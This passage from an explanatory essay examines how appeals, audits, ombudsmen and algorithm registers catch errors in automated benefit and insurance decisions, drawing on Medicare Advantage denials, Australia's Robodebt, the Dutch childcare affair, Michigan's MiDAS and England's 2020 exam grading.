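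Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, about 470,000, and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, about 380,000, so appeals changed roughly 9% of all denials.

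Appeal and reversal rates vary widely among insurers. Patients of Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, appealed 1.6% of denials, while CVS patients appealed 19.9%. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials, and Centene reversed 95.5%.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025. This newer figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't show that appeals became less successful. The insurers published percentages without saying how many appeals they had received, so one that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

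Reversal rates also vary by type of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers in June 2024 and examines requests to enter skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. The insurers denied 12% of requests, patients or providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. For other care after a hospital stay, the reversal rates were much lower, at 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to a summary by the American Hospital Association (AHA).

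UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, reversed 99.7% of the nursing facility denials that people appealed, as Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. At that rate, an appeal hardly tests whether the patient needs the care, and a denial mainly affects people who don't appeal.

### How many of these denials were automated

None of these figures separates automated denials from human ones. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* cites a 2024 survey of 93 large health insurers, which found that 84% used AI for some operational purposes. Those purposes could include anything from sorting post to recommending a denial.

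*AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) collects the evidence that automation has increased denials. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating the process. Minutes of an internal meeting show that the company approved one automated model after noting that it increased denials. The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, which has used an algorithm in coverage decisions, handled half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's study. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers processed requests themselves.

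This is suggestive, but naviHealth may also have received different patients, and a rising denial rate doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong. Ziegler accepts that insurers disclose too little for anyone to establish what the AI caused.

Denials are hard to classify as human or automated. Since 2024, a federal rule has required a doctor or other suitable professional to review any denial of treatment as not medically necessary, and the biggest insurers say they already did this. Patients suing those insurers allege that the reviewers risked losing their jobs if they departed from the algorithm. If that is true, many denials counted as human decisions were automated in practice.

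### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. In the invented figures for the council, reviewers reversed 221 of 620 appealed refusals, or 36%, although only 9% of all its refusals were wrong. The two rates differ because people with good cases appeal more often and reviewers also make mistakes.

The gap in Medicare Advantage may be much larger. Ziegler cites a 2022 report in which the inspector general estimated that 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Yet insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. She says this reversal rate may overstate how often insurers are wrong, because stronger cases are more likely to be appealed and the insurer may receive documents that were missing the first time.

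Missing documents also make it unclear what counts as an error. Suppose a doctor forgets to attach a scan, the insurer denies coverage, and the scan then proves that the patient needs the treatment. The insurer decided reasonably on what it had, but the patient still went without care she was entitled to. Researchers will count fewer errors if they judge denials by the original file rather than by the patient's condition.

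The same appeals data are therefore compatible with very different numbers of uncorrected errors. If 80.7% of the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed in 2024 were also wrong, about 2.9 million wrong denials remained uncorrected. If instead only 13% of all denials were wrong, as in the older study, and every reversal corrected one of those, the number was only about 150,000. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, and only a careful review of denials that nobody appealed could narrow the range.

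A lawsuit against Humana, another large insurer, cites a reversal rate of over 90% as proof that an algorithm called nH Predict is inaccurate, without accounting for this problem. Ziegler thinks that figure is probably inflated for the same two reasons. She still finds the reversal rates worrying, which seems fair, because an insurer that reverses its decision in four out of five appeals should at least find out why it keeps refusing coverage it later approves.

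A low overturn rate is no more reassuring, because it may mean either that the first decisions were good or that the reviewers were stubborn. In 2025, insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Both rates are well below the 67% in Medicare Advantage. One possible reason, which KFF takes from the inspector general, is that Medicare Advantage insurers know an independent reviewer will automatically see any denial they uphold. The other two programs have no automatic outside review, so their insurers may have less reason to look closely at appeals.

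The same caution applies to online platforms. The Digital Services Act requires them to publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The reversals cover only decisions that users complained about. The out-of-court dispute bodies see an even more unusual group, the users willing to take a dispute outside the platform, so a high success rate there is weak evidence about the many posts that software removes without any complaint.

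### Who doesn't appeal

An appeal rate of 11.5% isn't a failure in itself. Some people don't appeal because they agree with the decision or have too little at stake. If Ruth has lost £40 and thinks she has an even chance of getting it back, the appeal is worth £20 to her, and she may reasonably prefer not to spend an evening on it. A doctor whose first request fails may prescribe something else instead of appealing.

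But many people don't know that they can appeal. Ziegler reports a 2023 survey in which 35% of people with Medicare were unsure whether they had a right to appeal, and another 7% believed they had none. Most (61%) didn't know which government agency could help with an insurance problem. Denial letters should tell people that they can appeal, but government auditors found that nearly half of Medicare Advantage insurers were sending incorrect or incomplete ones.

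Doctors know the system better, but Ziegler notes that they also appeal very few denials, because they lack time or don't trust the process. This matters a great deal to patients too ill to write their own appeals.

An appeal also has to succeed in time. Carol Clemens, one of the patients suing UnitedHealth, was in a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse and couldn't walk unaided or eat solid food. According to her complaint, the insurer refused to pay for a longer stay after ten days. She appealed at once and lost the next day. With nobody to pay, she went home, and three days later she fell and suffered a severe brain bleed. A richer patient could have paid for the bed herself while she continued to contest the decision. Medicare's average payment for a stay in such a facility was $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests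 for Post-Acute Care*, and few people can easily find that much money at a few days' notice.

Other reasons don't show up in figures like these. A claimant who reads little English may not realise that a letter contains a decision and a deadline. Ruth might worry that if she complains, the council will go through the rest of her file. Even if she has done nothing wrong, that could stop her from complaining, because the council has already made one mistake about her and she could fear another.

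Wealth can also spare people the automated decision. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase for the unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal treatment from a human. One of her examples comes from a parent who dealt with American child welfare services, where predictive software flags poor families who use publicly funded mental health care as possibly mistreating their children. Families who pay a private therapist for the same conditions never appear in the software's data. Lévesque also argues that governments and well-known users escape the crude automated moderation that other people face on social media.

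In her account, power lies in being able to choose to use helpful systems and stay out of harmful ones. She doesn't claim that avoiding technology is always a privilege, since travellers pay to use automated border gates because they are quicker. She leaves the question of exactly who has this choice to further research.

A comparison of appeal rates would miss the private patient in her example, who files no appeal because she has received no automated decision. Officials and newspapers often listen to patients like this one, who may never learn how badly the software treats everyone else.

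An organisation could also treat people differently according to how likely they are to complain. Ziegler quotes an internal UnitedHealthcare email about a group set up to "identify cases which may result in an appeal" and correct them beforehand. She sees this as evidence that the prospect of review improves behaviour. She may be right, in which case appeals also prevent errors that a count of reversals doesn't include. But an insurer that can predict who will appeal could correct only those people's cases and leave its other mistakes in place.

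### Correcting more of the errors

The council could try to get more people to appeal, or it could correct errors without waiting for an appeal. The following table compares several remedies, using the invented figures of 1,000 wrongful and 10,000 correct refusals and the same imperfect reviewers.

| What the council does | Wrongful refusals corrected | Correct refusals wrongly reversed |
|---|---|---|
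| Keeps the present appeals | 96 | 125 |
| Doubles the appeal rate in both groups | 192 | 250 |
| Doubles it only among people wrongly refused | 192 | 125 |
| Reverses every case with the same fault, where one fault caused 600 errors | 638 | 125 |
| Reviews a random 5% of refusals instead of hearing appeals | 40 | 125 |

Ziegler recommends more specific denial letters and grants to community groups that help people appeal. A notice that only tells people they can appeal might encourage everyone equally, as in the second row. A letter that explains the refusal should do better, because it shows Ruth that she has a good case and some other claimants that they don't.

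Representation has a similar advantage. An adviser who reads the scheme's rules can take on the strong cases and tell people when an appeal is hopeless, which brings the result closer to the third row. The adviser can also write the letter for someone who is ill, frightened or unsure of the language. But advisers cost money and help only the people who find them.

Automatic forwarding, as in Medicare Advantage, saves people from having to file a second appeal, but it doesn't help the much larger number who never appeal at all.

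Random review reaches people who would never appeal, and it reaches rich and poor equally. In the table, it does badly at correcting errors because most decisions in a random sample are already correct, and careless reviewers change some of those to wrong ones. It is much better for measuring errors. If the sample also included approved claims, it would show how often the software pays people who aren't entitled.

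Continuing to pay during an appeal would let Ruth wait for the result, but it helps only people who appeal. If the council gave every claimant two weeks' notice before stopping payments, and had someone telephone those who didn't reply, it would also protect people who don't open their post. Neither measure would help a patient whose insurer refuses a new treatment, because there is no existing payment to continue.

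Of the approaches in the table, reversing every case with the same fault corrects by far the most errors. If 600 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals happened because the software misread four-weekly pay, one successful appeal would be enough for the council to search its records and repay all 600. Correcting the usual 9.6% of the other 400 would bring the total to about 638. This is easier with automation than it was with caseworkers, because the software made the same mistake each time and the council can use payroll dates to find the affected cases.

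This wouldn't work for every kind of error. Whether a patient needs another week in a nursing facility depends on her condition, so reviewers may learn nothing about other patients from her successful appeal. The council also has to recognise that the error over Ruth's two paydays is an example of a wider fault, because an officer who only restores her benefit and closes the file will have corrected one error out of 600.

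## When appeals fail to correct the system

Ruth's appeal will help the other 599 people only if someone connects her case with others like it and tells a manager who can change the software. The manager then has to accept the ruling, correct the rule and repay everyone it affected.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people won their appeals and the rulings explained what was wrong, but the government kept using the same method for more than two and a half years.

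### How Robodebt created debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used software to look for people it had overpaid in social security. The software used income averaging, which meant taking a person's income for a longer period from tax office records, spreading it evenly over the fortnights in that period and comparing the result with what the person had declared. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

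Suppose Daniel is out of work for the first half of the year. He claims benefit for those 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no earnings. He then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $26,000 by the end of the year.

| | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| What Daniel earned per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| What averaging assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The software concludes that Daniel hid $1,000 of earnings in every fortnight he claimed. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above $100, a simplified rule, he seems to have received too much each fortnight by:

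0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450

Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of $5,850. Daniel really owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes, but many benefit recipients do casual work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, told ANU Reporter that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. Robodebt therefore penalised people for working in the way the law encouraged.

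Ruth's council made the opposite mistake. Its scheme requires averaging, but its software doesn't do it. Either method can be correct, so an auditor has to compare the software with the law for each benefit.

Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof. When the software found a mismatch, the recipient had to explain it, and if she didn't, the government decided she owed money. Someone who had lost her payslips could end up with a debt that nobody had shown to exist. The government could then take the money from her benefits, tax refund or bank account. According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each.

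### Why the rulings didn't stop it

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful. Other members reached similar conclusions. Carney later counted 220 such rulings. A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* attributed a figure of at least 424 to the official inquiry. Even the higher figure is only about one ruling for every thousand people with unlawful debts.

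Each ruling settled one person's debt, and the department that ran the scheme didn't apply the reasoning to anyone else. The official inquiry, a Royal Commission, found in 2023 that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning", according to The Canberra Times.

The public couldn't read the rulings either. The tribunal heard these cases at its first tier, where hearings were private, the claimant was the only party to attend, and decisions weren't published, as a judge explains in the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. If the government thought Carney was wrong, it could appeal to the second tier, which published its decisions. It didn't appeal, and AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) asked whether fear of publicity was the reason.

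In a University of Sydney (2023) article, Carney said the government had "gamed" the tribunal by never appealing rulings against it. He said it also didn't tell all tribunal members about those rulings or mention them in later cases. A claimant in 2018 might therefore have had to start from scratch on an argument that others had already won.

Some officials may not have known how the tribunal was ruling. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry she hadn't read a key ruling and that 400 staff couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. Staff had other work, but they could have divided the reading, at about 33 decisions per person a year, and passed on the decisions that questioned the scheme's legality.

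The department also avoided a ruling when one woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Officials recalculated the debt from her actual income instead of letting the test case proceed, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). This removed the dispute that could have led to a public judgment on everyone's debts. Ruth's council could do the same by quickly paying anyone who threatened to take it to a tribunal.

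The government stopped using averaging as its only evidence in November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. That same month, the Federal Court declared a debt of this kind unlawful and the class action began.

### What would have stopped Robodebt soonest

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed files when tax records did not match declared income. Removing that step allowed the government to raise debts on a huge scale without anyone checking payslips. But averaging was also unlawful when a person did it, and a clerk using that method would have reached the same $5,850 for Daniel.

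Officials had been warned before the scheme began. According to the inquiry's report, which Beach quotes, in-house lawyers raised concerns about averaging in late 2014. A document given to ministers in February 2015 said that new legislation would be needed. But the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and said that no legislation was required.

Officers who had to sign off on debts could have prevented many false ones if they had been free to obtain payslips and reject the averaged figure, but would have prevented almost none if they only checked that the software had divided correctly. Publishing Carney's ruling and requiring the government to appeal or follow it could have stopped the scheme in 2017.

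A legal audit before launch would have stopped the system soonest, provided the auditor could block the launch. Government lawyers had already spotted the problem, so another warning that officials could ignore would probably have achieved little.

### Paying for the mistake

In 2021, a court approved a settlement of about $112 million. The inquiry later made public thousands of documents about the scheme, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In 2024, two members of the class action asked to challenge the settlement so they could claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

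Beach approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million on 23 June 2026. It includes $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million to run the payment scheme. Because the parties settled, no trial decided whether the officials had committed the alleged wrongdoing.

People whose money the government took under an unlawful debt can generally choose either a fixed payment of $1,750 or an individual assessment. Some others can get $1,000 if they show the debt caused them loss. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects the individual payments to start in mid-2028, more than 11 years after Carney's first ruling.

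The government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts, but only people who registered can receive the new compensation. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS News.

 

The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost at more than $2.4 billion.

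### Dutch courts that upheld a harsh rule

Australia's rulings were correct but not public. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents could appeal to public courts, but for years the judges sided with the government.

The tax authority often made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over a small shortfall or missing paperwork. A parent who had received €10,000 but failed to pay €300 of her own share of the childcare costs could have to return all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this approach until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed smaller repayments. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

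Software contributed to the harm. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications staff should examine, and the model used non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. But people chose the all-or-nothing rule, applied it and upheld it in court, so another official following the same rule would not have changed the outcome.

An appeal could have been the fastest way to stop the harsh repayments if the judges had adopted their 2019 interpretation of the law earlier. An audit of the risk model could have exposed its use of nationality, but parents would still have faced the same repayment rule.

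### Fraud findings without a human check in Michigan

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS find people guilty of fraud without a human check. The agency sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer used, and it could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The agency then demanded that people repay their benefits, with penalties of up to four times the amount. People who sued alleged that the system spread their wages evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over longer periods.

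The state later re-examined the cases. Huq's figure of 85% is the error rate for findings the software made alone. About 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part were also wrong, so having a person involved was far from enough to prevent errors. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates doesn't show exactly how much the staff helped.

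The missing human check mattered more here than in Robodebt. Fraud depends on whether someone meant to deceive, and a mismatch between two records can't establish that. But the agency also chose to treat silence as suspicious and to impose severe penalties.

Requiring officers to find evidence of intent and sign off before accusing anyone would probably have stopped the false findings soonest. An early audit could have worked almost as quickly, since about 17 findings in a random sample of 20 would have been wrong. Appeals were a poor safeguard because some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

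### A reversal through protest in England

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers ranked their pupils and predicted their grades, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades to fit each school's past results. The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades teachers had predicted. It gave more weight to teachers' predictions for small classes, which tended to help private schools.

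Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August and let pupils have their teachers' grades where these were higher.

Individual appeals could hardly have achieved this. Pupils could appeal only through their schools and couldn't challenge their teachers' rankings. Many also had no error to point to, because the model had worked as its designers intended.

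The pupils' protests worked partly because they all got their results on the same morning and could compare them. Robodebt letters arrived separately over several years, so a recipient could easily think she was the only one who had made a mistake. The pupils also had support from parents, teachers and newspapers, which people accused of cheating the benefits system often lack.

The grading model overrode human judgement rather than removing it. Ministers wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, which would have disappointed many pupils under any method. Judging pupils by their schools' past results added to the unfairness. An independent audit, published before results day, could have stopped this soonest, and having teachers sign off on unusual results might have caught the worst cases.

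Protest can force a government to drop a bad method without producing a good one. After the reversal, A-level grades were still inaccurate, and the share of entries given an A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38% in 2020.

### Making agencies act on rulings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the new tribunal publish first-tier social security decisions that raise important legal or policy issues. It also wanted the departments to identify such decisions and alert senior officials to them. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

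Publication would have let Daniel quote Carney's reasoning, but the department could still have ignored it in other cases. A stronger safeguard would give an agency a fixed time either to appeal a ruling on the law or to apply it to everyone. This would have forced the Australian government to defend averaging in public in 2017. But a single mistaken ruling could cause upheaval, so the agency should be able to ask the higher body for a quick decision and pause the disputed rule in the meantime.

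The rule wouldn't have helped Dutch parents, because the highest court supported the harsh approach. They needed someone outside the courts to challenge it.

### When to suspend the software

The Royal Commission also recommended that, where the law allows, the government stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. That protects people who complain, but to protect those who don't, an agency could suspend the software after finding too many errors.

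Suppose Ruth's council has experienced staff re-decide 20 random cases each month, and it suspends the software if it got four or more of them wrong. If 5% of the software's decisions are wrong, the chance of a suspension in any month is about 1.6%, or roughly one suspension every five years. If 30% are wrong, the chance is about 89%. At MiDAS's error rate, suspension would be almost certain in the first month.

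The staff must also check whether the software's rule is lawful. If Australian officials had tested Robodebt by averaging the same income again, they would have found no errors, even though the method was unlawful.

Legal rulings need a separate trigger, since one correct ruling can show that a rule is unlawful for thousands of people. The council should also count the cases it concedes before a hearing. Otherwise it could avoid a suspension by conceding every case it was likely to lose.

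### Ombudsmen and algorithm registers

An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies, can look for a pattern without waiting for a court case. But a summary of the Robodebt report, released by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, lists the country's ombudsman among the checks that failed to hinder the scheme. In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but he could not order it.

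The Royal Commission proposed legally requiring departments to help the ombudsman and giving the ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information. Those powers would help an ombudsman find a fault, but someone else may still have to make the agency fix it.

Algorithm registers, public lists of the software a government uses, are meant to help outsiders find such faults. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined one Dutch city's entry for Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. They worked with four city employees, two people from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups.

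The researchers mapped the system and its safeguards using the register and other public documents, and six participants added what was missing. The researchers then used a method from industrial safety to look for places where a safeguard might fail or never receive the information it needed.

One weak point was the complaints process. The city passes each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, and according to its internal assessment, it didn't track error rates. The city might therefore never compare complaints in a way that reveals a shared fault. The assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", but that is hard to establish without counting them.

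The register showed outsiders that the city had assessed the risks but did not include the findings. De Troya and colleagues concluded that the information was too abstract for ombudsmen and campaigners to use. Their study covers eight people and one program, and it describes only possible failures. They found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. They also cite research suggesting that registers can lead organisations to review their own systems.

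A welfare adviser could quickly find the problem at Ruth's council if the register entry explained that the software compares calendar months and listed successful appeals by reason. An entry that gave only the description "checks income against payroll data" would reveal very little. The Royal Commission similarly recommended making the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts and considering a public body to audit the systems.

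### Letting groups contest a system

In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri describe a shift in American and European law towards involving the groups that data and AI systems affect. They argue that these groups should have rights of their own, including forms of a group right to contest AI systems.

Unlike a class action, such a right could let a union for school kitchen staff challenge the council's monthly comparison without first finding a member who had lost money and was willing to go to court. The council also couldn't end the challenge by restoring Ruth's benefit, the way Australian officials did by recalculating the debt in the test case.

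Being consulted is weaker than having a right to contest a decision. For example, a council could consult a union about a piece of software and then keep the software unchanged. With a right to contest, the union could demand a reasoned answer and take a refusal to a tribunal.

Groups can also neglect some of the people they represent. A union might concentrate on its own members and overlook workers elsewhere who are paid every four weeks. Even people in the same case can have different interests. The new Robodebt settlement gives nothing to people whose debts were calculated from the real income they reported in reply to the government's letter. A tribunal hearing a group challenge would need to ask who was missing, and individuals would still need their own appeals when their problem differed from the group's.
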